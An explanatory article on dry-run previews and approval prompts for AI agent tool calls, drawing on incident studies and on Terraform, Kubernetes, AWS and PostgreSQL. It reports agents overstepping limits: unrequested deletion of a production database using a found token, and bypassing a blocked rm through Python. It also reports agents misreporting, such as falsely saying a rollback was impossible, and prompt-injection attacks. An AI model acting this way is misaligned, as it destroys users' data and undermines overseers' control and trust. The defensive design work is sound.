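# Dry-run previews for AI agent tool calls

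## Tool calls, side effects and dry runs

A dry-run preview predicts what an AI agent's action will change before the action runs, so that a person or an automated reviewer can approve or refuse it. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, which are programs that edit files, query databases, send email or place orders. Much of this work is harmless, but an agent sometimes deletes a folder that nobody backed up or emails the wrong customer. It often works with its user's privileges and faster than the user can follow. Many products therefore hold risky actions until a reviewer approves them, and the reviewer needs some idea of what each action will do.

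Programmers solved a version of this problem long ago for ordinary commands with the *dry run*, in which a program lists what it would do without doing it. Agents make the problem harder because they choose their own actions, sometimes hundreds in a session, and many of their tools have no dry-run mode.

### From the model to the tool

A language model produces text and cannot delete anything by itself. To act, it writes a *tool call*, a structured request to run a named operation with given arguments. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes a request as consisting of an identifier, the tool's name and an object holding the arguments. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for offering tools to agents. Its release notes (2026) give a complete example of a call to the tool `search`, with the query "otters" as its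 only argument.

The *harness* is the program that receives the request, runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model reads the result and either writes another call or finishes. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never receives the code behind a developer's tool. It sees the developer's description of the tool and, after the call, the result. So when an agent explains what a call is about to do, its explanation may be based on little more than that description.

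An *approval prompt* pauses the loop between the model's request and its execution. The harness holds the call, shows the user something about it, and runs it only if the user agrees. Until then the model has only written a request, so if the user refuses, there is nothing to undo and only time is lost. Some tools don't allow this pause. Anthropic runs its own web search and code execution tools on its own servers, and the developer's application usually first sees the call after it has finished.

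The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call and that applications ask for confirmation, but it leaves the interface to each application. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six harnesses for coding agents. For files inside the user's project folder, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot asked before writing, while Codex CLI, OpenCode and Cursor wrote without asking. These rules cover only the harness's own file tools. Agents also have a shell tool that can run any command, and most harnesses match the command's text against a list of patterns to decide whether to allow it, block it or ask the user.

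In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that four relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time. The balance has since shifted, and a program now often reviews tool calls in the user's place. In August, Anthropic made a mode with fewer routine prompts and continued security checks the default on several plans (Mboizi, 2026, *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users*).

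### Calls that read and calls that change things

Most harnesses don't ask the user for approval when the agent only looks at something in the project. Approval matters for calls with an *effect*, a change outside the conversation such as a new file, an altered database record, a sent message or a payment. Disclosing data also counts as an effect, and it can't be undone. Reading a file doesn't change the disk, but if the file holds a password, reading it can pass the password to the company that runs the model, or to an attacker who has slipped instructions into the agent's material. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that exposed a login token to the model by printing a configuration file.

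The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets developers add hints that a tool only reads or that its changes are destructive. If a tool has no hints, a client should assume that it changes things and may destroy them. But nothing guarantees that a hint matches the tool's behaviour, so in a March 2026 post the MCP maintainers told clients to distrust hints unless they come from a trusted server.

A label also covers a whole tool, while the effect depends on the particular call. The same shell tool can list a folder's contents in one call and delete them in the next. Even a single command can be read-only in one use and not in another. `sed`, a standard text-processing command, often only prints altered text to the screen, but it has subcommands that write to files. Zhong and colleagues' cases include a flaw in Claude Code that let `sed` commands pass the harness's read-only check and write wherever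 an attacker wanted.

### Dry runs and the three meanings of "preview"

The file-copying program rsync has a dry-run option, `-n`, that lists the files it would copy or delete without changing anything. Its developers regard almost any difference between that itemised list and the list from the real run as a bug. Similarly, according to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, `terraform plan` reads the current state of servers and other infrastructure, compares it with a written configuration, and proposes the changes that would make the two match, without carrying them out.

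In both cases the program that would do the work also makes the prediction, and makes it from the actual state of the system. Much of what agent products show before a call involves nothing of the kind, yet it goes by the same name. Suppose an agent is tidying a project and calls a tool, `delete_files`, with the folder `~/project` and the pattern `*.bak`, a common ending for backup copies. A reviewer might see any of these:

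| What people call a preview | What appears on the screen | What it takes to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition of the arguments | "Delete all files matching `*.bak` in `~/project` and its subfolders?" | The call itself |
| Check that the call is valid | "Pattern accepted. Folder exists. Permission to delete: yes." | A look at the tool's rules and the agent's permissions |
| Prediction of effects | "43 files will go: 41 in `build/`, plus `customers.bak` and `contract.bak`, which have no other copy." | A search of the folder with the same matching rules that the deletion will use |

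Repeating the arguments helps when the reviewer can spot a mistake in them, such as the wrong folder, but the reviewer still has to work out which files the pattern matches. A validity check catches calls that would fail, but the calls a reviewer has most reason to fear would succeed, so they pass the check. Only the list of files shows the reviewer that a call would delete a customer database. In Git, the version control program, `git clean -n` lists what the clean-up command would remove without removing anything.

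One real accident shows how the three differ. An agent tried to delete a file whose name was a single tilde, `~`. It did not escape the character, so the shell interpreted the tilde as the user's home directory, and the command deleted that directory. A prompt that repeated the arguments would have shown a tilde, which is what a user who wanted to delete that file would expect to see. A validity check would have passed, because the directory existed and the user had permission to delete it. A list of the files to be deleted would have begun with the user's own documents.

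Only this last kind of information is a prediction, and *preview* is best reserved for it.

### Why seeing the command is not enough

A competent reviewer can sometimes read a command and infer what it will do. When one user asked Copilot to move a file, Copilot proposed deleting the entire folder, and the permission prompt stopped it. The command was plain and obviously did not match the request.

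The effects of other commands depend on code outside the command itself. `python3 setup.py`, a routine way to install a Python package, runs whatever code is in `setup.py`. Security researchers showed that an attacker could use a file name to plant instructions for Copilot, which then ran a malicious `setup.py` that sent system files to the attacker's server. Zhong and colleagues describe a similar scenario for `cargo build`, the standard command for compiling a Rust program. It also compiles the outside libraries the program depends on, which may include their own build scripts. A malicious script could read the user's SSH key, which gives access to other machines, and rewrite the user's shell settings. The approval prompt would show only `cargo build`, so the user couldn't detect the script by reading the prompt.

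Prompts can also make a small change look bigger than it is. When a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file, the harness showed a small shell script that tested whether the file existed, included an error message, made the edit and ran a search to confirm it, all to change a single word. The prompt included an option not to be asked again about `sed -i`, which would have covered in-place edits to other files as well. Another Codex prompt showed only the first of several chained commands, so the user approved the rest without seeing them.

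These cases come from the first systematic study of how agents misuse files, which Zhong and colleagues did before designing YoloFS, a filesystem that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. They collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026: 205 from GitHub issue pages, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blogs and 11 from the US government's database of software vulnerabilities. They excluded duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. To define labels for impact and cause, they first worked through 100 reports by hand. An agent then labelled all 290, and its labels for the first 100 were checked against the manual ones. The researchers reviewed the agent's output and refined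 the definitions as they went.

Public reports are not a representative sample of agent use, so none of these figures is a rate. People post when something has gone badly wrong and seldom when a prompt has worked, and nobody counted the sessions that ended well. The collection has 97 reports about Claude Code and 28 about Copilot, but the difference may only reflect how many people use each product and where they complain. The collection also covers only files, so it is of little use for studying payments or misdirected email. It does establish that certain failures happen and how they happen.

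User review played a part in 105 of the reports. In 31 of them, the approval prompt was uninformative because the user could not tell from the command it showed what would happen to the files. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often called "YOLO mode". A few reports have both labels, so the counts add up to more than 105. The researchers conclude that excessive and uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. The reports support "excessive" better than "uninformative", since they attribute the use of automatic approval to the hundreds of prompts users would otherwise have to answer in a session.

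Anthropic's data are consistent with that account but don't prove it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. The company takes this as a sign that review can become a habit, but grants that most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands that users were right to approve.

An approval screen that showed predicted effects could have helped the 31 users who had a prompt but could not interpret it. It would not have helped the 80 who had turned approval off, unless an automated reviewer read the prediction in their place. Automated review also has trouble with commands, and in 52 reports a harness filtered them by their text and missed what they did. For example, Codex blocked the deletion command `rm`, and the agent deleted the files through Python instead. A filter that received a prediction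 that the files would be deleted would not need to know every command that can delete them.

The argument for previewing tool calls, and not just cleaning up after them, is that the harm was often permanent. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks where the outcome was known, 40% were unrecoverable: 23% with total loss of the data and 17% with partial loss. Another 29% took the user substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to reverse. People probably post about permanent losses more readily than brief scares, so 40% is likely too high for accidents in general. Users also couldn't rely on the agent to alert them. In 68% of the cases where the reports recorded the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened.

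One of the permanent losses suggests that even a correct prediction can leave out information the reviewer needs. Anthropic's Cowork agent copied a set of legal documents and then deleted the 110 originals. The copied files were empty placeholders for documents in Apple's iCloud storage. A preview that listed the 110 file names to be deleted would have looked like ordinary tidying after a copy. To catch the problem, the reviewer would have needed to know that the copies were zero bytes long.

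## Deciding what a preview should predict

As the Cowork case shows, an accurate preview can still leave out the one fact that matters. Designers have to choose in advance which facts to include, and past accidents are the best guide. For *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected 253 reports of agent incidents from January 2025 to October 2026. In 72 of the cases they kept, an agent's own action did real damage outside any test or demonstration, and only 10 of those 72 involved an attacker. The most common cause, with 23 incidents, was that the agent acted on the wrong environment, path, recipient or amount. Language models assigned these causes, and a second labelling agreed in 55 of the 72 cases, so the counts are approximate. But a preview should expose this kind of mistake, since the request looks normal until someone sees what it will affect.

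| Field | Mistake it lets a reviewer catch |
|---|---|
| Exact objects and their number | A pattern matches too much, or the agent has confused two similar objects |
| Values before and after | The agent picked the right records but makes the wrong change |
| Environment | A command meant for test data reaches live data |
| Recipients and money | The address, amount, currency or unit is wrong |
| Knock-on effects | The call destroys things that it doesn't name |
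| Undo: whether, how and until when | The reviewer takes a permanent change for a temporary one |
| Values that nobody can know yet | The reviewer takes a blank for "no effect" |
| Time and state behind the prediction | The prediction rests on an outdated record |

### What the call will touch

The easiest check is a count of the items a call would affect. Wang and colleagues describe an assistant, running on the agent program OpenClaw, whose user had told it to suggest deletions but not make them. The assistant lost that instruction when it condensed its conversation history, and it then deleted more than 200 emails. A user who expects no deletions can tell from the number alone that something is wrong.

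Names are less reliable. In April 2026 a customer of Railway, a company that hosts applications and databases, had two storage volumes attached at the same path, and the database wouldn't start. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) describes deleting one volume to clear the conflict and choosing the one with the production data. A reader couldn't tell from its name, `postgres-volume-vnwG`, what it held. The amount of data on each volume and the date of the last change would probably have distinguished them. A preview needs to show some property of each object that lets a reviewer recognise it.

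A change to existing data can reach the right objects but give them the wrong values. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, ran agents built on small open-weight models through 9,468 trials on nine database systems. One task asks for a 10% increase on orders from Turkish customers. An agent that applies the increase twice changes the same orders as one that applies it once, so a count wouldn't reveal the error, but a few old and new totals side by side would. In another task, a nightly revenue report fails because five orders have negative totals. An agent can get the report running by deleting those orders, and a preview that shows five records before and none after makes it clear that they would be deleted rather than repaired.

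The environment needs its own field because commands often don't specify it. `FLUSHDB` empties whichever database the connection has selected. On Valkey, an in-memory database, 57 of Kaya and colleagues' trials with default settings lost protected data. In 23 of those, the agent meant to clear staging (the test copy of the system) but emptied production (the live one). The researchers had put the production data in the database where every connection starts, which raised the number, but real systems have similar hazards. Wang and colleagues recreated an accident in which a Replit coding agent deleted a customer's live database. In their version, the tests share a database with the live site, and the routine command `make test` wipes 1,206 production records. A preview should therefore identify the environment from the connection the call will use, not from the name of the command or folder.

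A preview also needs to show recipients and amounts in their final form. For an email, that means every address after any mailing lists are expanded, the attachments and, where possible, the source of the data in them. For a payment, it means an amount in a currency the reviewer thinks in. Wang and colleagues' collection includes a $441,000 cryptocurrency transfer in which the token amount was in the wrong unit. They also tested a malicious mail server that secretly added a recipient to outgoing messages. If that server had produced the preview, it could have left the added address out.

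### What follows from the call

Some of the worst losses a tool call can cause don't appear in its arguments. When a program deletes a customer record, the database may also delete every order linked to it (a cascading deletion). Backups deserve special attention because a reviewer may approve a risky deletion believing that a backup exists. Kaya and colleagues recount how, in February 2026, an agent working for DataTalks.Club ran `terraform destroy`, which removes the infrastructure that Terraform manages. The command deleted the production database and its automated snapshots. The data was recovered a day later from a snapshot that Amazon's support staff held internally.

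That agent was working from a stale state file, which is Terraform's record of the infrastructure it manages. A preview made from the same file could have been wrong in the same way. If the preview shows which record it used and how old it is, the reviewer at least has a reason to ask for a fresh one.

A reviewer can't tell from the command alone whether a change can be undone, because that depends as much on the system. Apache Cassandra, one of the databases that Kaya and colleagues tested, takes a snapshot by default before it drops or empties a table. None of its 432 trials ended in permanent loss of protected data, compared with 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite. The experiment favored Cassandra, though, because the researchers ran the recovery within seconds of the mistake and had purged the MySQL change log that might have helped to rebuild the data. The preview shouldn't rely on the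 agent to judge whether a change can be undone, either. After the original Replit deletion, the agent told its user that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback then restored the data. A useful undo field states how to undo the change, by when, and who can do it.

Some consequences stay unknown until the call runs. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) points out that an agent negotiating for its user cannot learn the other side's reaction without making an offer. The preview should mark such consequences as unknown, because a reviewer may take an empty field to mean that nothing will happen.

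### Effect types and footprints

Not every call needs all these fields. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, offer a way to sort calls. They built EffectWorld, a simulated office and shop in which small language models learn to use tools, and gave every tool one of four effect types:

- A *pure* tool computes its result from its arguments alone, such as turning "next Friday" into a date.
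- A *read* tool looks at stored information without changing it, such as listing emails.
- A *write* tool makes a change that someone can correct later, such as moving a calendar event.
- A *destructive* tool makes a change that nobody can take back, because it deletes data, reaches other people or moves money.

Kovalenko and Redchych classify actions by their consequences, so they count sending an email as destructive even though it technically only adds a message to a mailbox. The sender can't make the recipients unread it. Trofimov and Novikov give a more extreme example, in which a company sends an offer to a supplier, the supplier acts on it, and the company then withdraws the offer. The withdrawal succeeds, but it doesn't undo what the supplier did in the meantime.

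Each tool in EffectWorld also has *footprints*, which name the resources it reads and writes. The names are patterns filled in from the call's arguments. `update_event` reads and writes `event:{event_id}`, so a call for event 12 touches only event 12. `find_events` reads `event:*`, where the asterisk stands for any event. If an argument isn't known when a program analyses the call, an asterisk takes its place.

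The effect type can determine how much a preview shows. A pure call needs no preview, while a destructive call needs every field that applies. The write footprint provides a first draft of the list of affected objects, and an asterisk in it means the call might change any object of that kind. The preview needs more detail than this because `event:*`, for example, doesn't show how many events there are or what they contain.

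The scheme has gaps. It classifies a call that shows a password to the model as only a read. Like the MCP hints, its types also apply to whole tools, although the same deletion may be recoverable on one system and permanent on another. And a footprint covers only the effects its author thought of. If the developer of a volume-deletion tool forgets that deleting a volume also deletes its backups, the preview will omit the backups.

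These labels are more dependable when a harness uses them to hold a destructive call until a reviewer has seen its effects than when the agent must decide whether to ask first. Relying on the agent would be simpler, but when Kovalenko and Redchych added the labels to the tool descriptions, this only slightly changed how often their models asked for confirmation on unfamiliar tools.

### When each call is fine and the sum is not

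A preview can describe one call completely and still miss harm that the call causes in combination with others. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent that books a trip on a budget of 1,500 euros. To save time, it books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel. Each price is within the budget, so a reviewer who saw only one of the previews would have no reason to reject it. Together the bookings cost 1,600 euros. The agent notices the overrun, abandons the trip and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. The user loses 900 euros, even though both bookings worked exactly as their previews would have predicted.

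A running total helps only partly. Suppose the reviewer approves the flight and then sees that the hotel costs 700 euros when only 600 remain. The reviewer can refuse the hotel, but the flight is already paid for. Before either booking is made, the reviewer needs to know both prices and that the flight is non-refundable. Some services make this possible with a quote, which returns a price without booking anything, or with a hold that expires if nobody confirms it.

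When several calls draw on the same limit, such as a budget, a quantity in stock or a number of seats, the preview should cover them as a group. But agents often choose the next call only after seeing the result of the last one, so nobody can list the whole group at the start. The preview can still show how much of the limit earlier calls have used and which of those calls are final.

Repeated calls cause a related problem. An agent might pay an invoice, receive no confirmation, and try again, paying twice. The second preview on its own looks identical to the first. EffectWorld flags whether each tool is *idempotent*, meaning that calling it twice leaves the same state as calling it once. Moving an event to Tuesday is idempotent, but sending an email isn't. For calls that aren't idempotent, the preview should show any earlier attempt at the same action, including one whose outcome is unknown.

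### The PocketOS deletion

An accident on 24 April 2026 illustrates most of these fields. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, and it hosted its database on Railway. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database with a single request.

Its founder, Crane, wrote the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent had been doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. In an unrelated file, it found an access token that the company kept for managing web domains, and it sent Railway a `volumeDelete` request whose only argument was the volume's ID. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database.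 Guardrails fix that* and prints the same request. He confirms that the volume belonged to production and that the API deleted it immediately, while the same deletion in Railway's web dashboard could be undone for 48 hours.

Reports differ on whether PocketOS got its data back. Crane's post describes restoring a three-month-old backup and rebuilding recent bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Techzine reported that the data from those months could not be fully recovered. That was the situation on Saturday, but on Sunday Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, a report for ABC News. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC that this took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. The recovery is better supported because the customer and the supplier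 agree on it.

It isn't clear from Crane's and Abdelwahab's accounts whether the call destroyed the customer's backups or only cut off access to them. Crane wrote that the call deleted them along with the volume. According to Abdelwahab, a cascading deletion made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard, and Railway also keeps disaster copies at another site. A preview should go by what Railway had told its customers to expect. Its documentation page *Backups* includes the warning "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." The entry for the deletion call in Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* describes the deletion as permanent, and a Railway employee confirmed this in reply to antjanlaban, who had used the same call.

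The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of its reasons, since agents often misreport what they have done, but an environment field in the preview would expose that kind of mistake.

The preview below is a reconstruction. No such screen existed, and square brackets mark details that a real preview would have looked up.

| Field | Reconstructed preview of the `volumeDelete` request |
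|---|---|
| First line | **Permanently deletes the live PocketOS database and all backups kept on its volume.** |
| Object | 1 storage volume, ID beginning `3d2c42fb`, holding [size] of data, last changed [time] |
| Environment | Production. The agent's task is in staging. |
| Knock-on effects | Deletes [number] backups, the newest from [date]. The booking software loses its database. |
| Undo | None through this API. A deletion in the dashboard can be cancelled for 48 hours. |
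| Not known | Whether a recent copy exists outside this volume |
| Based on | Volume, environment and backup records read from Railway on 24 April 2026 at [time] |

A preview could have retrieved most of this information through read-only requests. Railway's API guide listed requests for a project's volumes, a volume's details in a particular environment, and its backups. But a list of backups doesn't show that deleting the volume also deletes them, so the preview's developer would have had to know about the warning in the documentation and include it.

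An ordinary confirmation prompt, such as Railway's, tells the user much less than a preview should. In version 5.6.1 of Railway's command-line tool, the prompt before deleting a volume gives the volume's name but nothing about its environment, size or backups. The prompt for detaching a volume from a service, a milder action, gives more information because it names both the volume and the service.

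### A preview that nothing requires

The reconstructed preview would have made a difference only if something had required it before the call. Railway's dashboard already let users review proposed changes before applying them, but the agent never used the dashboard. It had a token for the API, which carried out any authorised request. The command-line tool does ask for confirmation, but anyone, including an agent, can skip that by adding `--yes`.

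The preview requirement has to be enforced where the agent can't bypass it. Either the service refuses any destructive request that arrives without an approved preview, or the agent has no credentials that reach the service by another route. Crane asked for the service to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. Limiting the agent's credentials depends on narrow tokens. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted, but Abdelwahab lists types limited to one workspace or one project. He concedes that the token creation process didn't make the right choice obvious.

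Railway's main repair was a recovery period rather than a preview. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May that volumes deleted through the API now remain recoverable for 48 hours. For deletions, this is a stronger safeguard than a preview because it works even if nobody reads anything beforehand. It can't help with a sent email or a leaked password, and it creates a small new need for previews. In the support thread *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon describes repeatedly running the same deletions because the volumes still appeared in the list. The volumes were already in the 48-hour recovery period. A preview of the second attempt should have shown that a deletion was pending and when it would become final.

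### How much to show, and what goes first

A harness that showed every field for every call would bring back the excessive prompts that lead people to approve everything. Long previews also make the important line easy to miss. In the earlier `delete_files` example, an alphabetical list of 43 names would cover the same files as "41 build files, plus `customers.bak` and `contract.bak`, which have no other copy", but a tired reviewer will catch the problem only in the second version.

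An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that a preview should put the consequence of a call at the top. They used the rebuilt accidents that each model had repeated most often and added a short note after every tool output. With a neutral note that didn't mention the danger, the five models still caused harm in 83% to 98% of sessions. A note that gave only the dangerous fact reduced this to between 58% and 82%. When the note also spelled out the consequence, for example that the tests drop the production database, harm fell to at most 62%, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 1 session in 40. The agents themselves read these notes, so the result applies most directly to automated reviewers and only by analogy to people. The experiment was also small, with 7 to 11 cases for each model.

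A reasonable rule is that a preview should begin with the worst irreversible consequence, naming what will be lost or who will be affected. It should then show anything that doesn't fit the task, such as a production volume in staging work or a recipient outside the company, followed by totals, with the full list one click away. Under this rule, the PocketOS preview would open with the database and its backups, and the volume's ID, which was all the request contained, would appear further down.

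Applying the rule means judging which consequence is worst, and a tool can only partly do this. Railway's records could show that a volume was in production and had backups, but not that rental companies would have customers arriving on Saturday morning to collect cars, with no record of who they were. The owner of the data can supply some of that knowledge in advance by marking the few databases, accounts and folders whose loss would stop the business. The preview can then list them in its first line whenever a call touches them.

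## Previews that a tool computes for itself

The program that will carry out a call is usually the best source of a preview, because it already has a connection to the live system and the rules for interpreting the arguments. Some tools only check whether they would accept the request. Others work out the difference between the current state and the requested one. A database can make the change, measure it and roll it back. Developers call all of these "dry runs", so a designer has to check which one a tool offers.

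### Checking the request without predicting its effects

Requests to EC2, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that rents out virtual servers, accept a parameter named `DryRun`. In a request to launch servers, the parameter checks whether the caller has the required permissions, according to AWS's *RunInstances*. The reply is always an error, either `DryRunOperation` if the caller has the permissions or `UnauthorizedOperation` if not.

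The definition of `DryRun` covers only permissions, but AWS's *Error codes for the Amazon EC2 API* describes `DryRunOperation` as showing that the request "would have succeeded". The same list includes errors for an account that has reached its limit on running servers and for a shortage of capacity at AWS. A designer should assume that either problem can still make a launch fail after a successful dry run.

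The launch can also succeed with the wrong settings. If a request doesn't specify a network or firewall rules, EC2 chooses defaults, and a reviewer would want to see them along with the number of servers and the price. `DryRun` returns the same code for one small server as for a hundred large ones, as long as the caller may launch both. A permission check can also miss a mistaken deletion. The agent that deleted the PocketOS database would have passed one because its token allowed the deletion.

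In September 2026 AWS added a `DryRun` parameter to Kinesis, which carries streams of records between programs. Customers had previously tested their access by sending requests that Kinesis would reject because of its limits. AWS's *Amazon Kinesis Data Streams now supports a dry run feature* (2026) points out that if a limit had changed, the test could have succeeded and written unwanted records into the live stream.

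The new parameter checks permissions, the request's parameters and whether the stream exists. But according to AWS's *Test your permissions and request inputs with dry run*, if a customer encrypts a stream with its own key, the parameter doesn't check whether the caller may use that key. The dry run can therefore report that a request would have succeeded when the real one would fail. Customers have to test the key separately, and the key service has its own `DryRun` parameter.

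AWS bills a Kinesis dry run like the real request and allows only one per second on each stream. Dry runs in AWS Key Management Service also incur the normal charge and count against the customer's request quota, according to AWS's *Testing your permissions*. An agent that previews hundreds of calls in a session could use up a quota that the live application needs.

Reporting a successful dry run as an error can also mislead agents. When a dry run succeeds, Kinesis returns HTTP status 400, which normally means that something is wrong with the request. A model that sees the raw reply may try to "fix" a correct call, so the harness should translate the reply before it reaches the model or a reviewer.

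Google's *Change validation*, part of its API design guidelines, describes a more ambitious convention that uses a field named `validate_only`. When a caller sets it to true, the service should return the same status code, headers and body as for the real request, without executing anything. The service must check permissions and everything else it would check on a live request, and it must fail if it determines that the real request would fail. It may leave out values that don't exist yet, such as an automatically generated ID.

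The guideline's example is a request to post a book review. With `validate_only`, the reply would contain the review as the service would post it, and a harness could show this to the person reviewing the call. But if posting a review also emailed the book's author, the dry run would show this only if the real response did. Many responses include little beyond the object that the caller asked to change, so a preview that copies the real response can miss other effects.

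Services also differ in what they do with the field. Google's advertising API, for example, returns only errors for a `validate_only` request, not results. The parameter's name doesn't show how much the preview will predict, so a designer has to check each method's documentation.

At best, a successful validation shows that the service would have accepted the request at that moment, as far as it checked. Validation is worth running before review, so that reviewers don't spend time on calls the service would reject anyway. But the approval screen shouldn't show the result as "dry run passed", because a reviewer could easily take that to mean the call is safe.

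### Comparing the current state with the desired one

The `terraform plan` command can predict more, because it compares a description of the desired infrastructure with what exists. It starts with a *refresh*, which reads the existing objects from the services that host them and updates Terraform's record. The plan then lists the objects that Terraform would create, update, replace or destroy, with totals.

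A preview can't show values that don't exist until the change happens. HashiCorp's *Terraform data concepts* gives the example of a new resource that needs the ID of another new resource. The service assigns that ID when it creates the other resource, so the plan shows "(known after apply)" in its place. The missing value may be important. If it were the list of addresses that a firewall lets in, the reviewer would be approving the rule without knowing which addresses it allows.

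Unknown values can also make a plan list too much. HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* works through a case with two resources, `test1` and `test2`. The configuration changes `test1`. It also contains a data source, an item that Terraform reads but doesn't manage, with an explicit instruction to wait for `test1`. Terraform can't read the data until it has changed `test1`, so it can't tell what `test2`, which uses the data, will contain. It lists both as changing:

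`Plan: 0 to add, 2 to change, 0 to destroy.`

After the user approves, Terraform changes `test1`, reads the data, which has not changed, and leaves `test2` alone, for a final count of one change. A false alarm is less dangerous than an omission, but reviewers who see many false alarms will take the next warning less seriously. HashiCorp recommends removing the explicit instruction where possible and letting Terraform infer the dependencies.

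A preview can also omit changes because of the options used. With `-refresh=false`, Terraform skips the refresh, which saves time and requests but can make the plan incomplete or wrong. With `-target`, it considers only the chosen resources and their dependencies, and HashiCorp reserves this option for exceptional circumstances. An agent that writes its own `plan` command can weaken the preview by adding either option, perhaps because the full plan was slow, so the harness should run the command itself with fixed options.

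Terraform can't model some other effects. Developers can attach provisioners, which are scripts or commands that run after Terraform creates a resource, for example to set up a new server. HashiCorp warns that Terraform can't predictably model what they do, so a reviewer has to read the script. The refresh also covers only objects in Terraform's record. If somebody created a database by hand on a server that Terraform manages, a plan to destroy the server won't list the database.

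Terraform checks some of its predictions. According to HashiCorp, after a plugin updates a resource, Terraform raises an error if the resulting values don't match the planned ones. This check can expose a faulty plugin, but only after the plugin has made the change.

### Kubernetes on the client and on the server

Kubernetes, which runs applications across a group of machines, also works from descriptions of a desired state. For example, a user might submit an object that calls for ten copies of a web server. Its command-line program, `kubectl`, has two dry-run modes, one much more useful as a preview than the other.

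With `--dry-run=client`, `kubectl` prints the object it would send to the server without sending it. A reviewer learns little from this beyond the command's arguments. The preview doesn't show whether the server would add settings or reject the object, or whether it already has another object with the same name.

With `--dry-run=server`, `kubectl` sends the object to the Kubernetes server, which processes it almost as usual. The server fills in defaults, merges the change into any existing object and runs its admission controllers, plugins that can alter or reject a request. It then returns the object it would have stored, without storing it. Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) presents both this mode and `kubectl diff`, which compares the returned object with the live one. A reviewer might see `replicas: 10` become `replicas: 0`, along with any changes the plugins made.

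The Kubernetes documentation for version 1.36 mentions several details that matter to someone building a preview on this mode:

- Generated values, including random names, unique IDs and some network addresses, will probably differ in the real run. A preview shouldn't present them as predictions.
- The caller needs the same permissions as for the real request. A preview program therefore can't work with read-only credentials, and if a bug drops the dry-run parameter, the program makes the change.
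- In a direct request to the server, the parameter must be `?dryRun=All`. A bare `?dryRun`, which looks like a request for a dry run, allows side effects.

The server mode leaves out most of what happens after the server stores the object. Programs called controllers watch the stored objects and do the work, such as starting containers or creating disks. According to the Knative project, which makes an add-on for running web services on Kubernetes, controllers do nothing in a server-side dry run and nothing contacts external systems. A request can therefore pass even if the software image it names doesn't exist.

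This gap matters most for deletions. Applications on Kubernetes reserve storage through an object called a persistent volume claim. Deleting the claim can also delete the disk and its data, depending on a setting called the reclaim policy. The dry run returns the claim but not the disk. The tool has to look up the policy itself and add the disk to the preview if it would be deleted, much as a preview for PocketOS would have needed to include the backups.

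### Executing the change and rolling it back

A database can measure the effect of a change by making it inside a *transaction*, a group of statements that become permanent together when the program sends `COMMIT`. Until then, only the session that runs the statements sees their results. If the program sends `ROLLBACK` instead, the database discards the changes.

Suppose an agent wants to remove inactive customers from a PostgreSQL database. Each order refers to a customer, and each order line refers to an order. Both links have the setting `ON DELETE CASCADE`, which turns on cascading deletion. In a fresh session, the harness could run the following (the lines that begin with two dashes show the results):

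```sql
BEGIN;

DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_login < '2020-01-01';
-- DELETE 3

SELECT relname, n_tup_ins, n_tup_upd, n_tup_del
FROM pg_stat_xact_user_tables
WHERE n_tup_ins + n_tup_upd + n_tup_del > 0;
-- table         inserted  updated  deleted
-- customers            0        0        3
-- orders               0        0       58
-- order_lines          0        0      212

ROLLBACK;
```

The database's reply to the deletion, `DELETE 3`, counts only the rows in `customers`. A reviewer who saw only that reply would approve the deletion without knowing that it removes 273 rows. The next query reads PostgreSQL's count of the rows that the transaction has inserted, updated and deleted in each table, which includes rows deleted by the cascade. Adding `RETURNING *` to the `DELETE` would also list the three customers, but not their orders. To show the orders, the harness has to select them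 before it deletes anything.

This method is useful because nobody has to anticipate the cascade. PostgreSQL applies the actual condition to the actual data and fires the triggers, which are procedures that run automatically when rows change. If a rule forbids the deletion, the dry run usually fails with the same error as the real call. It misses violations of rules that the database checks only at `COMMIT`, because the transaction is rolled back first. The harness can force those checks by running `SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE` before the rollback.

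A rollback restores the rows, but the dry run can still leave traces or disturb other users:

- **Sequence numbers.** PostgreSQL numbers new rows from a counter called a sequence, and it doesn't reuse a number after a rollback. If a trigger recorded each deleted customer in a numbered audit log, this dry run would use up three numbers. The log would then have a gap that looks as if someone had removed entries.
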